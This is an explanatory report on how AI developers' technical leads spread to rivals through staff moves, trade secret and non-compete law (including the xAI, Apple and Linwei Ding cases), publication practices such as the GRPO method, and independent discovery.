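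Attempts to close other channels could lead more researchers to leave. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, partly so that competitors would benefit less from it. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses of researchers grew over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have driven away people who wanted to publish. The timing doesn't prove this, and current and former staff also blamed cash offers from rivals, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and frustration at Google's position in the race, which suggests that departures can result from falling behind as well as cause it.

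### Between China and the United States

Chinese universities educate a large share of the world's AI researchers. Abiri cites research finding that 47% of the top researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. That figure doesn't show where they later worked. Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, though it gives no number.

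Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists have salaries of around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

So American developers probably gain more know-how from migration than Chinese ones do. This would fit the fact that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, while leading American developers are often only weeks apart. But Chinese developers also have much less compute, which could explain the longer lag on its own.

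### What experienced hires have achieved

The quickest entrants had both experienced people and a great deal of money. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on the ECI from GPT-4 in early 2024, about three years after the company's founding. By then Amazon and Google had committed up to $6 billion to Anthropic. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres, and at its best it has come within a month of the frontier's trend line. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. If so, xAI caught up more by spending on compute than by bringing in unusually good technique.

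Mistral had less money, but within six months of its founding it released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. It has never held the overall lead. Both facts fit Mertens and colleagues' finding that technique matters most in small models and compute matters most at the frontier.

Several other companies hired equally impressive people but have shown fewer results. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, but by early 2026 its only product was Tinker, a service for adapting existing models. According to Verdict, former DeepMind employees founded the French start-up H Company, which raised $220 million and then lost three of its five co-founders. Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion without releasing anything, but it isn't trying to sell products and may have made progress that outsiders can't see.

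Meta is the hardest case to explain by a shortage of resources, since it had plenty of compute and could pay almost anyone. In April 2026, most of a year after the hiring began, Epoch AI still considered the outcome open. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the top scores on the ECI. Perhaps a group assembled from several rivals takes longer to become productive than one that leaves together, as Anthropic's founders did. People may also have expected too much too soon, given that Anthropic needed three years.

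Shazeer's return to Google shows how hard it is to measure one researcher's contribution. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from Character.AI. He became co-lead of Gemini, and people have credited him with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI in November 2025. But Google also had its own chips and thousands of other researchers, and nobody knows how Gemini would have fared without him. He now leads OpenAI's research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

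DeepSeek's progress suggests that a developer can approach the frontier without poaching researchers. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody who had returned from overseas had worked on its V2 model. Within a year DeepSeek was close to the frontier, though it could learn from papers and other developers' models.

Experienced staff seem to help companies catch up faster if those companies can also pay for compute. The effects of know-how and money are hard to separate because investors give billions to people who have worked at leading developers, so a departing researcher can bring both.

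### Evidence from Silicon Valley's engineers

Economists have used patents to study job moves in older parts of the technology industry. Each patent cites related earlier inventions, so the citations roughly show who learned from whom. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced where the patents citing important semiconductor patents came from and how the holders of major patents moved between firms.

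Almeida and Kogut found that inventors near the firm where an idea originated were more likely to cite that firm than comparable inventors elsewhere, but only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. This suggests that knowledge spread more easily over short distances in those regions. They also found that engineers' moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread locally. Other regions had neighbouring firms too, so being close to a rival was evidently not enough by itself.

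Silicon Valley was already known for job-hopping. In a literature review, Breschi and Lenzi (2010) cite AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 fieldwork, which described frequent job changes as a source of the region's strength. They also cite a 2006 study by Fallick and colleagues that found significantly higher mobility among college-educated computer industry workers in California.

This evidence supports the idea that AI researchers carry useful knowledge between developers, particularly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have large offices around San Francisco Bay. It gives no estimate of how many months of lead a move is worth. Patent citations miss failed experiments and debugging skill almost entirely, and regions where people change jobs often may differ in other ways that help ideas spread. A change in Michigan's non-compete law has given economists a cleaner way to study mobility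 itself.

### Who gains when people move both ways

Staff movement shortens a lead only if followers gain more from it than leaders do, and Epoch AI doubts that they gain much more. Researchers move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but they also move the other way, and the laboratories with the most compute can pay the most. The leaders also recruit from companies behind them. Meta is among the main sources of new staff for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry.

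Hiring an expert also doesn't remove a follower's need to do its own work. Epoch AI notes that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still have to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed their need to experiment.

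In the leader–follower equation, staff movement in both directions can shorten or lengthen the follower's lag, depending on how much the leader's hiring weakens the follower. In the earlier example, the lag settled at 6 months. If the exchange of staff makes the leader 10% faster and also raises the diffusion rate by 10%, the lag falls to 5.6 months, though the capability gap widens slightly, from 6 to 6.1 units. If the leader's hiring also halves what the follower can achieve on its own, the lag rises to 6.2 months and the gap to 6.8 units.

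## What non-compete and trade secret law can stop

An employer has two main legal ways to keep a departing researcher's knowledge from a rival. A non-compete clause bars the employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving, and the employer doesn't have to prove that anyone took or disclosed anything. Trade secret law lets the employee take the job and forbids only taking, disclosing or using particular confidential information.

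Non-competes are better than trade secret law at containing tacit knowledge, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which doesn't enforce non-competes.

### Where employers can bar the job

California's rule against non-competes dates from 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell their own company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court declined to add an exception for narrow restraints. Since January 2024, another law has applied the rule to contracts signed in other states, although courts there may not apply it.

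Californian employers can't get the same result by agreeing not to recruit from each other, because that breaks antitrust law. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department sued to stop them in 2010, and in 2015 the four companies settled a lawsuit by their engineers for $415 million.

Most other American states enforce non-competes that a court considers reasonable. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, issued a rule banning nearly all of them. The FTC estimated that non-competes bound about 30 million workers, or one in five. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, holding that the FTC had no power to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The ban would have changed little for AI developers around San Francisco Bay, because California already voids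 most non-competes.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had used such clauses to keep some departing staff from joining rivals for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used the clauses selectively.

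A year is longer than most of the measured lags between leaders and followers. A researcher who has waited that long may know few methods that the new employer hasn't already matched, though a feel for when a training run is going wrong should stay useful much longer. The figures on where people went after leaving DeepMind include staff in California, so they don't show how well the British clauses work.

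Chinese law allows the longest restrictions of the three. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer can use a non-compete to bind senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty of confidentiality. The restriction can last up to two years after they leave, and the employer must pay them every month it applies. If the contract doesn't set an amount, the Supreme People's Court's default is 30% of the employee's average monthly wage over the year before they left. DeepSeek or Alibaba can therefore hold a departing researcher to a non-compete, which OpenAI can't do.

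### Michigan's accidental experiment

The effect of non-competes is hard to measure by comparing states, because California differs from Massachusetts in many other ways. Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when it made non-competes enforceable, apparently by accident. A 1905 statute had barred their enforcement, and the legislature repealed it along with several others as part of an antitrust reform. Nobody had lobbied for the change, so it probably wasn't a response to how often engineers were changing jobs.

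In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) tracked inventors through their patents, counting a move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. They compared the change in mobility in Michigan after 1985 with the change in states that continued not to enforce non-competes, accounting for the troubles of Michigan's car industry.

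Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to those other states. The effect was stronger for inventors with firm-specific skills and for those who worked in a narrow technical field. The inventors in narrow fields look more like AI researchers, whose expertise is worth most to a handful of direct competitors.

An 8.1% reduction in each employee's chance of joining a rival would do little to keep a widely known technique inside a company. In the earlier calculation for DeepMind, the chance of an employee joining one of three rivals within six months would fall from about 3.6% to 3.3%. If 20 people know the technique, the chance that at least one of them joins a rival in that period would fall from 52% to 49%. With 50 people, it would fall from 84% to 81%.

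The comparison probably understates what a determined employer could do. Michigan's figure is an average over all inventors, including those who had never signed a non-compete or whose employers didn't enforce it. A company that held every researcher to a one-year clause would stop nearly all direct moves to rivals for that year. Some researchers would avoid the clause by moving elsewhere, though. In a later study, Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, found that enforcement led inventors to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-competes, and that those with the most influential work were especially likely to go. If Britain's rules have a similar effect on AI researchers, they push people towards California.

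### What a trade secret claim has to show

Companies in California have to rely on trade secret law instead. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and a company that sues under it has to show that:

- the information is valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't easily work it out;
- the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret;
- the defendant acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission, and knew or had reason to know that it was someone else's secret.

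Many of the things AI researchers know could meet the first two conditions, including the recipe for a mixture of training data or a record of which experiments failed. The third is harder. Working out the same technique independently is lawful, and so is reverse engineering, which means learning how a product works by studying it. (Whether training a model on a rival's outputs is lawful is a separate dispute.)

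The Act also stops courts from turning a trade secret claim into a non-compete. A judge can order someone not to use a secret, but can't bar them from a job merely because of what they know. Any conditions on the job need evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets. Before the Act, some courts had barred people from jobs on the theory that someone in a similar enough job will inevitably disclose what they know. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago used that reasoning to uphold an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months. A California appeals court rejected the theory in 2002.

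### xAI against OpenAI

Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI show that a trade secret case depends heavily on whom the company sues and what that person kept. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot and planned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had admitted taking its trade secrets.

Within days, xAI got something close to a temporary non-compete. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff. It also required him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. But the bar was to last only until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, after which he could take the job and bring what he remembered with him.

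In September xAI also sued OpenAI. The original complaint cited eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. The Daily Journal reported that she wrote xAI might have a claim against a couple of its former employees, but had alleged nothing to indicate that OpenAI had induced them to steal secrets or that they had used any after joining OpenAI. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its case but didn't get them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

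The amended complaint focused on how OpenAI recruited Li. He had described his work at xAI on reinforcement learning and on post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. OpenAI then arranged for him to meet the leaders of its own teams in those areas. In her order of 15 June, which Law360 published, Lin called questions about past work a routine part of hiring. She reasoned that if such questions were enough to suggest that an employer had encouraged theft, any employer who asked them might be liable.

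xAI also relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had failed to show that he disclosed trade secrets in it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again.

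At this stage of a case, a judge asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would amount to a violation if they were true, so Lin made no finding about what Li had taken. In June, xAI's suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. At the end of September, the court refused to make xAI pay OpenAI's $1 million in legal fees because xAI's allegations against OpenAI, though inadequate, weren't objectively specious, Konnath (2026) reported for Law360.

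If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such disputes, predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in AI cases. Stolen source code might turn up in a rival's code, but a better mixture of training data changes billions of weights slightly, and nobody can work out the mixture from the weights. Knowledge that an approach fails would be even harder to trace, because a company that uses it just doesn't run the experiment. Internal emails and experiment logs might provide the proof, but a company can see a rival's logs only if its case survives long enough, and xAI's case did not.

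### Apple against OpenAI

Apple has got much further in a dispute with OpenAI about hardware. On 10 July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's device company io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan now runs hardware at OpenAI, which is developing its first consumer device. The dispute is over information about hardware, such as batteries, power management and metal finishes, not about how OpenAI trains its models.

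Unlike xAI, Apple alleges misconduct during recruitment by one of OpenAI's own managers, Tan. According to the complaint, he pressed Apple employees to share confidential details in job interviews. Apple also alleges that he told new hires to hide their plans so that they could stay at Apple longer, and that he and his colleagues gave them an internal document describing how Apple checks departing staff, according to MacTech's *Apple’s trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI has been reassigned* (2026). Apple accuses Liu of keeping a work laptop and using it to download protected material. OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving and is treating ordinary interviews as theft.

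On 13 October Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to some of the evidence. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to hand over its interview guides and the presentations summarising what Apple candidates had discussed. Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research on batteries, power and metal finishes, and found that Apple had defined its own information too vaguely. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that the two sides' forensic experts disagree about how Liu used one file.

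The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction, and OpenAI promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. Davila can enforce the promise, which also requires OpenAI to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The promise isn't an admission, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI took or used any trade secrets.

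In late October, Davila widened Apple's access to include Liu's personal Mac mini and his activity since January on AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Codex, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*. Such records could help prove that a trade secret was used, because an engineer who asks an AI assistant to work from a stolen document may leave a dated record of the request.

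OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It says an employee who had joined from Apple and later returned there sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this. Hundreds of people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and Apple's lawyer said only a few of them had done anything wrong.

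### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Taking trade secrets can also be a crime. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began uploading its confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and at trial presented evidence of over 2,000 pages.

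While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that an intern scanned Ding's badge in California while he was promoting the company in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

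In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage carries a heavier maximum penalty and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts because the evidence did not show such intent or knowledge for the period covered by the charges. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

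Chhabria sounded sterner on 1 September, when he called the same conduct systematic and brazen and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000.

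Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The department used a 2023 law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these companies' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions like these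 could make investors check where a founder's technology came from, which may deter theft more than a one-year sentence does.

More than four years passed between Ding's first upload, which predated ChatGPT's release, and his sentence. A prosecution may deter other thieves, but it comes far too late to protect a lead of months. Civil injunctions are more useful for that because they come sooner. xAI got its order against Li within days, and Apple got OpenAI's promise in about three months.

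### Skill in the head, and the cost of restraining it

In each of these cases, the strongest evidence concerned files, devices or messages. The restraining order stopped Li from keeping xAI's documents, but he still knew how to do reinforcement learning. So the law mainly protects material too detailed to memorise, such as source code, data sets, chip designs and model weights. These can be extremely valuable, and without legal protection many more people would presumably take them. But a researcher who leaves with only good judgement about which experiments to run has broken no law, and rivals can ask about that judgement in interviews.

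Congress or California could allow stricter non-competes, but leading labs would then find it harder to recruit from rivals, as Anthropic does from DeepMind and OpenAI. A one-year clause could also have delayed Anthropic's founding. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because its firms each lost some secrets but all learned faster.

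Suppose stricter non-competes lower the diffusion rate by 10% but also make the leader 10% slower, because it can't hire the people it wants. In the earlier example, which had a lag of 6 months and a gap of 6 units, the leader–follower equation shows the lag rising to about 6.5 months and the gap shrinking slightly, to 5.8 units.

If the follower is a Chinese developer that hires few people from American companies, the rules would hardly change its diffusion rate, but they would still slow the leader. With the diffusion rate unchanged and the leader 10% slower, the lag falls to 5.8 months and the gap to about 5.3 units. The 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much faster a developer advances because it can hire from its rivals. But whatever the exact figures, a restriction that slows the leader without reducing what the follower learns shortens the lead.

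## What papers, blog posts and product launches reveal

Trade secret law stops protecting a technique once its owner publishes it. AI developers have published many of their best techniques anyway, because researchers want credit for their work and companies want to attract recruits and customers. How much a rival gains depends on what the publication leaves out.

### Four grades of disclosure

- A *full recipe* contains everything a competent rival needs to reproduce a result, including the design, the settings, the data and usually the code.
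- A *method without settings* explains a technique but omits much of the data, code or tuning that made it work.
- A *result without a method* shows how well a system performs but not how its developer built it.
- A *bare launch* shows only that something can be done.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Transformer paper, described each layer of the network, listed the training settings and came with publicly released code. Its two models used public translation data, and the smaller one took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips. A good team could check the result within days and start building on it.

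In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a method for how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, but they withheld much of what they had used to find it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* describes how they trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

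This rule saved rivals from training oversized models. But DeepMind kept its text collection and code to itself, and the best division of compute between model size and amount of training text depends on the text used. DeepSeek therefore had to run its own experiments for its first general language model. It found that 100 times more compute called for a model about 8 times larger with its early data, but about 11 times larger with its improved data.

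OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, stated that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, but withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That would help a rival decide whether a very large training run was worth the money, but would not show it how to carry one out.

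Most launches now come with a system card, a document that mainly covers a model's safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, explains that the product switches between a fast model and one that reasons for longer, but it describes the training data only in general terms and doesn't give either model's size. A rival trying to build something similar would learn little more from it than from a launch without a card.

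Even a launch without technical details helps rivals by showing that a goal is worth pursuing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI launching o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, from little public information. The American government's Smyth Report of 1945 revealed more than a launch does, because it also described which routes to the atomic bomb had worked.

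### Turning a published method into a working system

In February 2024 DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath. GRPO simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. Training a language model with PPO usually requires a second model of similar size to estimate how well each attempt at a task should go. GRPO avoids the need for a second model by comparing several attempts at the same question.

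If the model makes $G$ attempts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The algorithm limits how much each update can change these probabilities, and a separate penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

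A rival that has read the paper still has a lot to do:

1. *Write the software.* The formula takes only a few lines of code. Generating thousands of long attempts quickly and passing them to the chips that do the training is much harder.
2. *Choose a starting model.* If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The starting model must therefore succeed at least occasionally.
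3. *Collect questions.* They need answers that a program can check, and they can't be so easy that every attempt succeeds, because then the advantages are also zero.
4. *Write the checker.* A strict checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format, while a lax one rewards the model for finding loopholes.
5. *Tune the settings.* DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question for DeepSeekMath but 16 for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its reasoning model R1. It also cut the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.001. Copying the settings from the first paper would have given a rival the wrong values for a larger model.

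DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish those R1-Zero settings until September, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper. By then other developers had found settings that worked for them.

*DAPO*, a March 2025 paper by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much the missing details mattered. The team applied ordinary GRPO to the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that DeepSeek had used in one experiment. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, but the team's first version scored 30%. After five changes, their model scored 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

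The last change, replacing questions on which all the attempts got the same score, added 8 points. Ignoring attempts that hit the length limit, instead of marking them wrong, added another 6. Each gain partly depends on the order in which the team made the changes. The team then released its code and data, so about two months after R1 appeared, anyone could start from a full recipe for this kind of training.

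### Who adopted GRPO

Developers' own technical reports show how GRPO spread:

| Date | Developer and model or algorithm | What it did with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math | Scored attempts with both an answer checker and a separate reward model |
| April 2025 | Microsoft, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Added a short final stage of training on about 6,000 mathematics problems |
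| May 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | Trained on about 4,000 questions with checkable answers |
| June 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | Removed the drift penalty and used some of the changes from *DAPO* |
| July 2025 | Alibaba, GSPO | Replaced GRPO's token-by-token weighting, which had made large models' training unstable |
| August 2025 | Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | Removed the drift penalty |

Alibaba took seven months to adopt GRPO, but most of the others used it only after R1's release, when the method had been public for almost a year. AI researchers produced about 258,000 publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and few developers can afford to test many of the methods in them at scale. R1 showed them that GRPO worked well enough in a large model to be worth adopting.

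This record covers only companies that describe their training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say whether they use GRPO, a better method or one they developed earlier.

### How the leaders stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the share that came from each source. OpenAI published none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. Anthropic said the same year that it generally didn't publish research that improves capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

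Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. But The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists said the company had tightened its publication rules to protect its competitive edge. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer papers now.

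ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind did not publish some papers, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research in which Google's own models performed worse. Hiding poor results protects Google's reputation, but it probably does less to slow a rival than hiding a good method.

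According to a summary on a personal blog, joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded that early guidance on what researchers could publish saved them wasted effort, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be accurate, because a developer can publish hundreds of papers while withholding the few that would help rivals most.

Paper counts are a weak measure of openness for the same reason, but they suggest that industry is retreating from publication. Stanford HAI found that companies working without university partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024. Google researchers contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those had a university partner. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate.

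The decline may have started before ChatGPT. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences funded by large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Conference research as a whole has become easier to reproduce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and checked whether each documented the items another team would need to repeat the work. The share of empirical papers documenting at least five of these items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

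Developers of the most important models have become less open. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

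The Information (2026) reported in June that frontier companies were still cutting back on the research they published. They may eventually stop releasing their best models too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

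*AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report that, by November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Many thought their most capable models were too unsafe to release. If the labs kept those models internal, rivals would lose even the information that a bare launch reveals, unless employees leaked or boasted about what the models could do, as some of the interviewed researchers expected.

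### What Chinese developers still publish

Leading Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with each major model. DeepSeek's V3 report, from December 2024, gave the model's size, its attention design, the amount of training text and the chip-hours used. A year later, its V3.2 report explained how the company made GRPO more stable at larger scale. DeepSeek didn't release the training text for either model, so the reports describe its methods but leave out some of what another lab would need to reproduce the models.

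DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. DeepSeek also has less to lose from publishing than OpenAI, since a developer that is behind can publish much of its work without revealing anything the leader needs. Chinese companies may become less open if they take the lead or come to depend on selling access to their models. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was already moving towards closed releases.

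### Whether secrecy pays

The few examples with dates suggest that withholding details can delay a rival by months. Rivals took about two months to work out and publish the missing details of R1's training, and seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's six-month embargo is as long as many of the measured lags between leaders and followers. When a lab withholds several papers, the delays overlap, because rivals can work on all the problems at once. Rivals may also shorten a delay by hiring someone who already knows the answer.

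Secrecy makes recruitment harder. Apple barred its AI researchers from publishing until 2016, when it dropped the ban as it struggled to compete for academic talent. If DeepMind's stricter publishing rules also drove staff away, as Zeki's researchers suspect, those who left could carry techniques to rivals before any embargo ended.

Secret work also gets less outside checking. Two years after the Chinchilla paper, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed some of its data from a chart and found that one of its three estimates of how best to divide compute between model size and training data was faulty. They could do this only because DeepMind had published the chart. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators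 publish, Reuters says*). Such control could keep useful techniques from rivals, but it would also make it hard to tell whether an evaluator who reported no problem had found none or had been kept from publishing it.

A developer can try to publish its safety research and withhold the rest. OpenAI, for example, released a paper on GPT-5's method for answering risky questions safely but revealed little about how it had made the model more capable. Some research is hard to separate this way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human preferences, which they hoped would make the systems safer. The same approach later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

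The leaders also gain from other developers' openness. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute read the academic literature and can copy methods published by rivals with less, as Microsoft did with GRPO. A leader does best if it stops publishing while everyone else continues. If everyone stopped, each developer would have to rediscover more on its own, and those with the most compute for experiments would probably lose the least.

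## How often developers find the same technique independently

Even if developers stopped publishing and stopped hiring each other's researchers, several might still find the same technique independently. This happens often enough in science to have a name, multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus in the 17th century, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated oxygen in the 18th.

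In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention needs existing ideas and tools as well as able people. Once these are widely available, someone else will probably make the invention if the first inventor doesn't. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that it often goes unnoticed because scientists abandon their own work when a rival publishes first.

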